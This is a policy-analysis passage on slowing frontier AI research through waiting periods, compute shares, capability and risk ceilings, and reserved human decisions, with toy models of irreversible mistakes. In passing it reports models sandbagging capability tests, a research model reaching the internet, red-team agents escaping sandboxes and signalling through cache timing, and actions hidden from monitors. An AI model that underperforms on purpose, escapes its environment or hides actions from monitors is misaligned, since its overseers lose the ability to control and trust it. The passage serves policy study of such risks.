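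The formula assumes that each generation must help build the next. In practice, a company can carry on with the previous model while the new one waits, so it loses only the difference between the two. To represent this, let *A* be the research ability of the newest model, and suppose that it improves continuously. Without a wait, it grows in proportion to itself, d*A*/d*t* = *aA*. With a wait, the best model available for research is the one from *w* weeks ago, so

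d*A*/d*t* = *a* × *A*(*t* − *w*).

Ability then settles into exponential growth at a lower rate λ, where λ = *a* × *e*^(−λ*w*). The table shows the effect on two imaginary companies. Without a wait, the first company's models would double in research ability every 26 weeks, and the second's would double ten times as fast.

| Wait | Doubling time, slower company | Doubling time, faster company |
|---|---|---|
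| None | 26 weeks | 2.6 weeks |
| 14 days | 27.4 weeks | 3.8 weeks |
| 60 days | 31.4 weeks | 6.5 weeks |
| 90 days | 33.8 weeks | 8.0 weeks |
| Nine months | 46.5 weeks | 15.3 weeks |

The wait again slows the faster company more, but it no longer sets a maximum speed. If *a* keeps rising, λ also rises, but much more slowly.

More detailed forecasts also suggest modest delays. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland (2026) reports the group's own estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.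 A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The 60-to-90-day estimates generously assume that the wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027. Both sets of figures come from the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he supposes that six more generations remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that all progress stops during each wait. Even then, the waits would add only 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half that because they assume research continues on the older model.

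Häggström wants Anthropic to stop building such systems, so he judges the wait by how long it postpones a catastrophe. A wait could also have the more modest aim of giving people time to find a model's faults before its successor depends on them. But 14 days is short for that too, since companies have sometimes taken eight weeks or more to correct an error.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether Anthropic is keeping to the wait. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research, and compares the wait to a written rule that a coding agent may ignore. Amodei's answer to the general problem of checking is to have outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, as some bank supervisors do in banks.

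A permission system like OpenAI's Control Room could also help enforce the limit by blocking a new model from doing capability research until its waiting period ended. Evaluators could then check the system's records instead of trying to watch everyone's work, though they would still have to make sure that staff labelled the jobs honestly.

The law would also need to define when training ends. Developers train models in stages, and an unfinished model may already be good enough to help with research. If the waiting period began only when the company declared the model finished, the company could use it for research before then.

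### Only older models

AI Futures Project suggests a stricter version, in which models must be at least nine months old before they can be used in AI research. In the delay equation, this raises the slower company's doubling time from 26 weeks to 46.5, and the faster company's from 2.6 weeks to 15.3. If AI barely speeds up research, the rule would do little to slow it, so AI Futures Project hopes that people who doubt rapid self-improvement will accept it. Naam, for example, thinks the self-improvement loop is far too weak to sustain itself. If so, a nine-month limit would cause little delay.

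The rule could hurt a company that already relies on its newest models. If it took effect in December 2026, companies could use only models that had finished training by early March. At Anthropic, the rule would probably reverse much of the increase in automation between February and August, though some of that increase may have come from staff getting better at using models they already had.

The public might get each model before the company's own AI researchers could use it. AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage, because society would have time to respond to a model before it helped build the next one. Millions of users might also notice faults that a small group of testers missed.

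Auditors would have to decide what counts as AI research, which would be harder than checking a model's age. For example, a new model that repairs a company's general software tools may help the company's researchers work faster, even if the model is never used in an experiment. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to make this distinction with some practice. The group would prefer to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop these exemptions if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade.

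A model's age can also be misleading. If fine-tuning didn't restart the nine-month period, a company could gradually turn an old model into a new one. But if every small change restarted the period, the company might put off security fixes. A workable rule would probably let companies repair faults without restarting the period, but restart it when independent tests showed a substantial gain in research ability.

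### Fixed shares of computing power

Companies need computing power to train models and to run experiments. AI Futures Project suggests requiring a frontier company to use at least 70% of its computing power to run models for outside customers, and at least 25% for openly published safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. A rule requiring 100% for outside customers would amount to a pause, because the company could not train at all.

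A limit on computing power would also cover work that doesn't depend on automated researchers. OpenAI's Pachocki attributes his company's acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and less to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). METR, by contrast, tentatively attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. If Pachocki is right about OpenAI, a waiting period would not affect most of its acceleration, but a limit on computing power would slow it.

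Auditors would need extensive access to check that the outside customers were real. Otherwise, a company could sell computing power to a partner that used it to generate training data and sent the data back. AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on records of customers' use. It thinks protecting whistleblowers might be enough to enforce the shares if the penalties were harsh, but it would prefer auditors.

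Safety research is harder to check, since much of it also makes models more capable. AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the code and results instead of asking an auditor to classify every project. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would then pay for it alone and share the benefits with all its competitors. But safety researchers might produce less useful results if they avoided the company's best models and methods to keep publication from revealing them. AI Futures Project suggests starting with a 5% share and some approved exceptions to publication, then moving to 25% if the arrangement works.

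AI Futures Project admits that fixed shares add most of their extra time while models are relatively weak. Suppose three advances would take 12, 6 and 3 months at full speed, and a limit on computing power makes each take twice as long. Of the 21 months this adds, 12 come before the first advance and only 3 before the last. But extra time is most useful at the end, when the danger is greater and AI systems can help more with safety research. A three-month wait for each advance would add only nine months in total, but would spread them evenly across the three advances.

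A fixed percentage limit would also weaken as companies buy more chips. Suppose a company now uses half of its computing power to make its models more capable, and the rule allows only 5%. AI Futures Project assumes that safety research would contribute as much to capability as another 5%, so the effective share would be 10%. If the company's total computing power triples every year, 10% of it will equal the original half after about 18 months. To keep research slow, the government would have to keep lowering the percentage or cap the absolute amount of computing power used for this research.

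### Limits on capability growth

A government could limit how fast models improve without telling companies how to do their research. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require such limits, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, enough time for a company with a 12-week build cycle to complete six models.

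Such a limit requires a reliable measure of capability. METR's estimates of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the method. If the law had allowed at most 1.5 times the old pace, Anthropic could have argued that it was complying, and a regulator that it was far over the limit.

Growth rates also take time to measure. The fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, for example, had to last several months before it counted. In the earlier example of a company working at three times its original speed, the point of no return came after 7.7 weeks. A limit based on measured growth could therefore take effect after some choices had become practically irreversible, unless companies had to forecast the effect of a training run before starting it.

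Pachocki has proposed a ceiling on capability itself. Developers would agree not to cross it until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He would base the ceiling partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better).

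The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI tests its models on text from its internal codebase that it has kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematics problems that the company had been giving its models. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for this model. A seemingly small improvement in log-perplexity can therefore greatly change what a model can do.

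Pachocki expects further new abilities between about 0.68 and 0.70, but this range is an extrapolation, and he has not suggested it as a ceiling. He has not specified a first limit or said when it might take effect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

Perplexity is harder to improve by teaching a model the answers to particular tests, but it misses a lot of what a model can do. A model that has learned to reason at length can solve harder problems without getting better at predicting text. Companies also test their models on different data, so a score of 0.76 at OpenAI may not mean the same thing as a 0.76 at Anthropic. Pachocki acknowledges these problems and wants companies to combine perplexity with other measures.

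A series of ceilings would act as a rate limit if developers had to reach a milestone before passing each one. Unlike a fixed wait, this would tie any delay to learning something, which is what makes waiting valuable. But if researchers took years to reach a milestone, or the companies could not agree on whether they had reached it, the limit would effectively become a pause.

### A ceiling on risk

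The most flexible proposal limits risk instead of speed. The AI Futures Project suggests giving several independent assessors the same access as a company's employees. Each would estimate the risk from the company's work over a future period, and the government would stop the company from letting the weighted average of these estimates exceed a limit. A company with strong safeguards could then move faster than one without them. It would also have a reason to use a safer method even if that method needed ten times as much computing power.

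AI Futures Project gives the example of limiting each company to a 1% existential risk per month. It imagines that unrestricted development would have a 75% chance of leading to an irreversible AI takeover, and that the limit could lower this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran a constant and independent risk of 1% a month, their combined risk would reach 40% after about 17 months. AI Futures Project calls the limit enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour, and a plane crash is far less serious than an existential catastrophe.

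A number like 1% suggests more precision than any assessor could provide. Assessors have no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a frequency, so their estimates would depend on judgement. Companies would have a strong reason to press for low estimates. A government could also use the judgements to punish a company it disliked. That would be harder under a rule about computing power, because the same number would apply to every company.

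AI Futures Project described this as the ideal system if governments could run it well, but has become more critical of relying on it now. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) considers a similar system in which companies must convince auditors that each model is safe before using it. He argues that no one currently knows how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so companies might carry on as before but with official approval. He also warns against waiting until a model is nearly dangerous before slowing down, because the methods for slowing down may work less well than expected.

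Amodei's fifth principle has a similar difficulty. It would block the training or use of models that reached certain capability levels without matching gains in safety and security. Lifland prefers limits on the computing power used for research, but still thinks governments should be able to block a model, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks themselves.

This disagreement matters for the claim that rate limits could replace human decisions. Auditors can check a waiting period mostly from dates and records. A risk ceiling requires people to judge each company's plans, so it would still depend heavily on how good their decisions are.

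### Ways around the limits

A company that had to wait after each new model could respond by making fewer, larger improvements. To keep its original pace under the simple formula, it would have to make each improvement (*c* + *w*)/*c* times as large, where *c* is the cycle length and *w* is the wait. With a four-week cycle, each improvement would have to be 1.5 times as large under a 14-day wait and about 4.2 times as large under a 90-day wait. Larger improvements are harder to check because they combine more changes, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users did.

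Companies couldn't avoid the whole delay by taking larger steps, because larger steps usually need more research and computing power. A regulator could also make the wait depend on the size of the improvement, say 30 days for a small one and 90 for a large one. But if small improvements were exempt, companies would have an incentive to divide a large improvement into many small ones. The legally required wait Amodei proposes would apply only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so regulators would need to add up successive changes instead of judging each one alone.

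While a new model waits, companies could also have people and older models design experiments and prepare data for it, then run everything as soon as the wait ends. A company might also rush through its research before a limit takes effect, like traders who sell early because they expect a trading halt. AI Futures Project warns that even a pause on training would let companies generate data for later use. It also worries that if an international slowdown left many chips idle, development could suddenly speed up when the agreement ended.

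Anthropic's latest delay shows that stopping one stage of the work may achieve little. The company postponed pretraining of its next model, the first and longest part of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January, but continued its other research. Lifland estimates that this will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Researchers can use the six weeks to improve their methods, then train a better model in January.

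Anthropic used the time to move more people to security and monitoring, and it found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. To prevent a burst of saved-up research after the wait, a government could limit computing power throughout the wait and let a company return to full speed gradually. That would let safety work get ahead.

A company could also evade a limit by training a model to do badly on the capability tests that trigger it, then using the model's full ability in research. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch this by fine-tuning the model on research tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities. Automated auditors could also search the company's work for attempts to train a model to underperform. Keeping the tests private would make it harder to prepare for particular questions. Auditors would need access to models that the company uses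 only internally, because none of these checks helps if they don't know a model exists.

The exemption for safety research may be the hardest gap to close. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is useful for safety, but also makes the model a better research assistant. Ending the exemption would make the rule easier to enforce but could defeat its purpose, because the extra time is more valuable if safety research can continue at full speed. Requiring companies to publish exempt work seems a reasonable compromise. They could still learn something useful from it, but they couldn't keep the advantage to themselves.

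### Rivals at home and abroad

A company that slows down alone may fall behind. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that a company holding back a model can lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so none wants to go first even if all would prefer to slow down. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

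OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. This may protect OpenAI from being undercut, but one careless company could lead others to weaken their safeguards.

If the law imposed the same limit on every frontier company, each would lose much less relative to its competitors. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for everyone, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days on its own. He wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. That support is far from certain, because President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development.

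Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should delay whatever its rivals do. Even for someone less alarmed, a limit that only one company follows can have some value because it makes that company's mistakes easier to undo. But competition can reduce this benefit by shrinking the budget for fixing them.

Developers in other countries could ignore an American law. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, but would be 13 to 14 months behind without American companies to follow. They learn from the outputs of American models, published research, and methods American companies have already shown to work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power or automated research to shrink the American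 lead, but probably not eliminate it.

AI Futures Project reaches a similar conclusion, estimating that China would take about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. It adds that American companies cannot yet protect their models from theft by a foreign government. If these companies race ahead, China might steal a more powerful model almost as soon as they build it. A slower pace would give them time to improve their security.

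By these estimates, the current American lead is long enough to allow a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, even if Chinese developers don't slow down at all. Lifland expects that waiting period to delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by at most five months, which is less than the lead. Under the nine-month rule, however, if American companies released their models to the public before using them for research, Chinese researchers with access to those models could be using newer AI than American researchers. Enforcing the rule might then require restricting who could use a new model, as well as how its developer used it.

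A longer slowdown would be much harder for the United States to sustain alone. Lifland believes that making the risks very small would take many years, far more than any American lead allows, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Amodei also wants coordination with China, along with strict controls on chip exports, but seems more confident that US rules could greatly reduce the danger.

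### Benefits that arrive later

Slowing research also delays any benefits it would bring. Amodei, who now argues for slowing down, gives a personal reason for moving fast. His father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI does cure most major diseases, some people will die because the cures came later.

A limit on building new models need not restrict existing ones. 80,000 Hours points out that doctors, scientists and businesses could keep finding uses for today's AI even if nobody built anything more powerful. Under the 70% rule, customers might get more computing power than they do now. But this doesn't help a patient whose treatment depends on a discovery only a future model could make.

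The length of the delay matters as well. Suppose that superintelligence would bring the same benefits every year for a century, and that a catastrophe would destroy all of them. With Gould and Bostock's 126-day delay, we would lose about a third of one year's benefits, or 0.35% of the total. On these assumptions, a 60-day waiting period would be worth having if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than 0.35 percentage points. This calculation treats benefits to future people as compensation for losses to people who are ill today, which some would reject.

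wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, makes a stronger version of the case for continuing. The essay argues that recent progress depends on a great wave of investment, which would be hard to restart if a pause broke it, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than running even a moderate existential risk. If so, a pause could be a practically irreversible choice itself.

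The argument applies less to limits that let companies keep training and selling models. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when Amodei announced the 14-day wait and the six-week delay. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought. A rule that left only 5% of computing power for building more capable models would test investors' patience much more.

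## How much of the benefit of human decisions a rate limit would keep

Whether these delays are worth accepting depends partly on how much they would protect us compared with keeping people in charge. The model of the point of no return gives a rough estimate for one kind of protection, the ability to undo mistakes. It doesn't cover accountability or legitimacy, which even the strictest rate limit would not provide.

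### Fast AI, slow AI and people

Imagine three companies, each willing to pay up to 100 times the original cost to undo a bad choice:

- In the fast AI company, AI systems decide at full speed. The compounding rate *g* is 1 per week, so the point of no return *T*\* comes after 4.6 weeks.
- In the rate-limited company, the same AI systems decide, but a limit holds *g* to 0.2, so *T*\* is 23 weeks.
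- In the human company, people decide at their usual pace. Here too *g* is 0.2 and *T*\* is 23 weeks.

All three make bad choices equally often. As in the earlier comparison of hidden faults, the chance that a bad choice is still unnoticed at the point of no return is *e*^(−*T*\*/*m*), where *m* is the average time until someone notices it.

Suppose people's mistakes take eight weeks to notice on average, and AI systems' mistakes take just as long. In the fast AI company, the chance that a mistake goes unnoticed past the point of no return is *e*^(−4.6/8), or 56%. In the rate-limited AI company and the company with human deciders, it is *e*^(−23/8), or 6%. The rate limit and the human deciders each cut the chance by about 50 percentage points, so the limit keeps all the benefit of human decisions.

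Suppose that AI checkers share the blind spots of the AI systems they check, and *m* for AI mistakes is 24 weeks. The limit lowers the chance from 83% to 38%, a gain of 44 points. Human deciders would lower it to 6%, a gain of 77 points, so the limit keeps a little under 60% of the benefit (44/77). If AI systems conceal their mistakes and *m* is 80 weeks, the limit gains 19 points out of a possible 89, or about 22%.

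| Average time to notice an AI's mistake | Fast AI | Rate-limited AI | People | Share of the benefit that the limit keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 32% | 0.3% | 6% | 120% |
| 8 weeks | 56% | 6% | 6% | 100% |
| 24 weeks | 83% | 38% | 6% | 58% |
| 80 weeks | 94% | 75% | 6% | 22% |

The top row shows that if AI mistakes were easier to find than human ones, a slow AI would be safer than a slow person. AI mistakes might be easier to find because, as Chan and colleagues point out, AI systems leave extensive logs of their work and reasoning, and companies can watch agents continuously in a way that people would not accept for themselves.

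All these inputs are invented, so the percentages are not forecasts, but they show which unknown matters most. Changing *m* from eight weeks to 80 reduces the share of the benefit that the limit would keep from 100% to 22%. If the company would pay ten times as much for repairs, that share would rise from 58% to 70% when *m* is 24 weeks, and from 22% to 30% when it is 80. To judge whether a rate limit can replace human decisions, it would therefore help most to find out how long AI mistakes stay hidden compared with human ones.

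The calculation also assumes that slowing research doesn't change *m*. If a fault only shows up when a successor trains on the flawed data, slowing all work to a fifth of full speed would also delay its discovery fivefold, from eight weeks to 40. The chance of not finding the fault before the point of no return would then be *e*^(−23/40), or 56%, the same as at full speed, so the limit would achieve nothing. This is another reason for a limit to allow small trials and full-speed testing. But slowing research also tends to reduce *m*, because reviewers can read a larger share of the work when agents produce less of it.

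### How far the proposed limits would go

Most of the proposed limits would cut the compounding rate less than fivefold. The next table shows the share of the benefit of human decisions that a wait would keep. It uses the faster of the two imaginary companies from the discussion of waiting periods, whose models would double in research ability every 2.6 weeks without a wait. It assumes that *g* starts at 1 and falls in proportion to the growth of research ability.

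| Wait before a new model joins research | *T*\* | AI mistakes take 8 weeks to notice | 24 weeks | 80 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 6.7 weeks | 25% | 9% | 3% |
| 60 days | 11.5 weeks | 64% | 27% | 9% |
| 90 days | 14.1 weeks | 77% | 35% | 12% |
| Nine months | 27 weeks | 104% | 65% | 26% |

On these assumptions, Anthropic's 14-day wait would keep at most about a quarter of the benefit, even if AI mistakes were noticed as quickly as human ones. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would keep most of the benefit if AI mistakes were noticed that quickly, but only about a third if they took three times as long to notice. Only the nine-month rule slows this company below the human pace.

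A rate limit would help less at a company that had only doubled its speed, as METR estimates Anthropic has. If *g* had risen from 0.2 to 0.4, the chance that a mistake with an *m* of eight weeks outlasts the point of no return would have risen from 6% to 24%. Returning to the old pace would lower that chance by 18 percentage points rather than 50. A rate limit mostly protects against a speed that companies may reach later.

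### If AI systems choose better

The comparison so far assumes that people and AI systems make bad choices equally often. Suppose instead that 2% of people's choices are bad but only 1% of an AI system's are, and that both work at the slower pace. Out of 1,000 choices, people would make 20 bad ones, of which an average of 1.1 would become irreversible. The AI system would make 10 bad ones, and if its mistakes were just as visible, an average of 0.6 would become irreversible. Requiring human deciders would then make irreversible mistakes more common than letting the AI system decide at the same pace.

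This advantage disappears if AI mistakes are much harder to notice. If *m* were 24 weeks, the AI system would leave 3.8 practically irreversible mistakes despite making half as many bad choices as the people. To match them, it would have to make about a seventh as many bad choices as they do, or a thirteenth as many if *m* were 80 weeks.

An AI system working at full speed would have to make a tenth as many bad choices as people, even if its mistakes were equally visible. Better judgement can therefore make up for speed, but only if the advantage is large. Chan and colleagues think more capable AI systems might make fewer errors than people, but they also list reasons for more errors, such as poisoned training data and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task).

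These figures are for a fixed number of choices. In a year, the fast company would make about five times as many choices, and so about five times as many bad ones. It would also get five times as much done, so counting mistakes per choice is the fairer way to compare deciders. Someone who cares mainly about surviving the next year might reasonably prefer to count mistakes per year, which makes a rate limit look better.

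### Human approval at machine speed

A company could instead require a person to approve each choice while its agents carry on at full speed. If people made every choice and their mistakes took eight weeks to notice, 56% of those mistakes would still last beyond a point of no return at 4.6 weeks. That is no better than leaving the choices to an AI system whose mistakes take as long to notice.

Genuine human decisions would help more if AI systems hid their mistakes. When *m* is 80 weeks for AI and eight for people, replacing the AI with people at full speed would lower the chance from 94% to 56%. This keeps 43% of the benefit of a slow human company, about twice as much as the rate limit does in the same case. But people can't genuinely make decisions that fast. Someone who had to approve 1,000 choices in a 40-hour week would have 2.4 minutes for each. If it takes an hour to understand a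 choice, they could properly examine only 40. Even if they caught 70% of the flaws in those 40, they would stop less than 3% of all bad choices.

Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research and using that understanding to control it. A person can sign off on a decision without doing either, and Chan and colleagues expect time pressure to make people careless. Clymer and colleagues note that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear.

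Some researchers have already moved away from checking each piece of work. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, writing as roon, who says staff have no choice but to ask another copy of the Astra model to read what the first one produced. They also cite a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. At its highest step, Claude starts most of the agents itself, and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Cherny put Anthropic one step below this and moving towards it. A person who monitors by exception sees a bad choice only after an automated monitor flags it, so how soon they notice depends on that monitor.

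People can oversee more projects by auditing only a sample of them. Bodkin and colleagues suggest 17 comprehension audits a quarter as a modest budget. If 25% of a company's projects would fail an audit, auditors working at that rate would find the first failure after about three weeks on average. If only 5% would fail, it would take about 15 weeks, which is long past the fast company's point of no return but well before the slow company's. Bodkin and colleagues also suggest giving staff two months to relearn an important system after its expert leaves. At full speed, *T*\* would pass twice in those nine weeks, so a rule that is reasonable at the human pace would leave a long gap at the machine pace.

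A company could make its agents wait until someone had understood each change. This would make the approvals meaningful, but it would also slow the company down. People who have seen human approval work well have usually seen it at a human pace, so we can't tell from their experience how much of the protection came from the pace.

### Reserving a few choices for people

A rate limit could leave most choices to AI systems while people keep a few of the most important ones. Amodei has something like this in mind when he writes that companies need both to steer in the right direction and to slow down. He has long argued that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI.

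Reserving a choice for people helps most if an AI system's mistake would stay hidden for much longer than a person's, if a great deal of later work will depend on the choice, or if the choice affects how quickly people find other mistakes. Clymer and colleagues recommend that developers thoroughly understand their methods for training systems, testing them for dangers and designing safeguards by the time AI agents automate most internal research. They define that point as when a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its researchers and engineers.

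The choice of goals for a successor's training meets all three conditions. Those goals influence almost everything the new model does, including how it reviews other models' work. An AI system that chose them could pass its own faults to the successor, or choose goals that suit itself. Each model involves few such decisions, so people would have time to consider each one properly.

Release is a strong candidate for requiring a human decision because a company can't take back weights it has published. A rate limit gives people more time before release but doesn't make them use it. Release also affects the public directly, so the case for having someone accountable is stronger than it is for a choice between two training methods.

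Changes to monitoring may deserve human attention most, because a bad one makes every other mistake harder to find. Suppose a rate-limited company makes 1,000 choices, 20 of them bad, and a faulty change to its monitors raises *m* from eight weeks to 24. The share of bad choices that outlast the point of no return rises from 6% to 38%, so the faulty change makes about 6.5 more bad choices irreversible. Clymer and colleagues describe how this could happen deliberately, with a model meant to judge other AI systems failing to report their harmful behaviour.

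A further calculation shows how reservation and a rate limit work together. It assumes that the reserved choices account for half of the harm that bad choices could do, and that people's mistakes take eight weeks to notice. The entries again show how much of the benefit of a slow human company each policy keeps.

| Policy | AI mistakes take 24 weeks to notice | 80 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit alone | 58% | 22% |
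| Reserved choices alone | 17% | 21% |
| Both | 79% | 61% |

Reserving choices for people achieves little alone because AI systems still build on those choices at full speed. Someone who takes eight weeks to notice a mistake is little help if it becomes irreversible after 4.6 weeks. With a rate limit, the same person usually notices in time. In the right-hand column, the two policies together keep more of the benefit than the sum of what each keeps separately, so they complement each other when AI mistakes are well hidden. If AI mistakes were as visible as people's, the rate limit alone would keep all the benefit and reserving choices would add nothing.

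The result depends on people reserving the right choices. If the reserved ones accounted for only a tenth of the possible harm, the combination would keep 62% in the middle column, barely more than the limit alone. People would probably not think to reserve the choice of the flawed data filter. Amodei, in a passage quoted by Häggström, counts writing code to filter data among the "mundane and unremarkable" things companies have long used AI for. OpenAI's reward for goblin metaphors must have looked minor too. A rate limit would also cover choices whose importance nobody has recognised.

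OpenAI already reserves some decisions, though not exactly these. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to use by employees, and again before release. A safety advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI accepts that its new requirements slow releases. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, the company also argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but OpenAI calls that standard an aspiration for now.

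Adding reserved human decisions to a rate limit can slow development further. Suppose a company would otherwise build a model every 12 weeks, but people take a week over each of three reserved decisions, one after another. The company would complete about 3.5 models a year instead of 4.3. If it also had to wait 60 days before using each model for research, people could make most of these decisions during the wait, and the additional delay might be close to zero.

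Requiring human approval for monitoring changes could be dangerous in an emergency, because a gap would stay open until somebody approved the repair. A company could let AI systems tighten monitoring immediately and require approval only to loosen it. The difference between tightening and loosening isn't always clear, since a change that reduces false alarms may also hide real ones, but doubtful cases could go to a person.

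Reserving decisions for people also concentrates power in whoever makes them, and those people may depend on AI systems for their evidence. Clymer and colleagues advise against relying on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. If the list of reserved decisions is short, people can more realistically look at some of the raw results themselves.

### What companies did with the time in 2026

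A rate limit would help somewhat even if nobody made a special effort to use the extra time. The 58% in the earlier comparison assumes only that the usual search for mistakes continues at the same speed. If the company used the time to halve *m* from 24 weeks to 12, the limit would keep 88% of the benefit, the same as if the limit halved the pace again. The pauses of 2026 are some evidence of whether companies would use the time this way.

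OpenAI's pause in August was the first time it had stopped parts of its AI development over safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its own rules required a pause once it judged that its Astra model presented a critical cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that staff used the two weeks to strengthen the environments in which models train and to extend monitoring, which had not covered all training runs and other work involving tools. Safety and alignment research moved into the more secure environments first. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* adds that OpenAI paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and had the engineers on those projects secure its systems with AI's help.

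These improvements did not prevent the next incident. The research model that consulted a chatbot in September had been stuck on a search task and got online through a configuration error. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, but the run continued for another two and a half hours, according to an incident report described in Infobae's *OpenAI dejará de entrenar su IA con acceso a internet* (2026). OpenAI's limit for resolving the most serious alerts was 30 minutes.

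During the pause that followed, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents escaped from virtual machines by combining several software flaws. They also found routes to the internet through internal services that the company had left running after the July break-in. Some communicated without a network or shared files by timing reads from a processor's memory cache. OpenAI fixed the flaws, and its agents found far fewer new ones as the campaign went on.

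That decline is encouraging, but it could also happen if the agents share blind spots and have run out of flaws they can see. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had separately found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

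Limited use of a model can also reveal faults that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that OpenAI gave to some of its staff. They saw new kinds of failure, so the company suspended access and used what it learned to build better tests.

The Straits Times reports that Anthropic also fixed security issues during its own delay. Together, these cases show that companies can use extra time well. But the accounts come mostly from the companies, and nearly all the work concerned security and misconduct. None of the companies has published how long it takes to find an honest mistake in training data, before or after a pause. The pauses may have greatly reduced *m* for break-ins but hardly changed it for a flawed data filter.

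It is also unclear whether companies would work as hard during a routine wait. OpenAI paused after warnings that showed staff what to fix, while a waiting period would start after every major model, including those that seemed fine. Anthropic announced its 14-day wait only on 30 November, so the policy has no track record yet. Competition may also weaken the effort. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be cautious without losing ground to rivals.

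Paul Christiano, an OpenAI Foundation board member who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, thinks AI companies should probably slow down now. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues for using the time to build the security, governance and risk management they would need to slow down later, when it matters most. Early delays therefore have some value even if they catch few mistakes. A company that has practised stopping its research and learned how long that takes is more likely to stop in time when a point of no return is only 4.6 weeks away.
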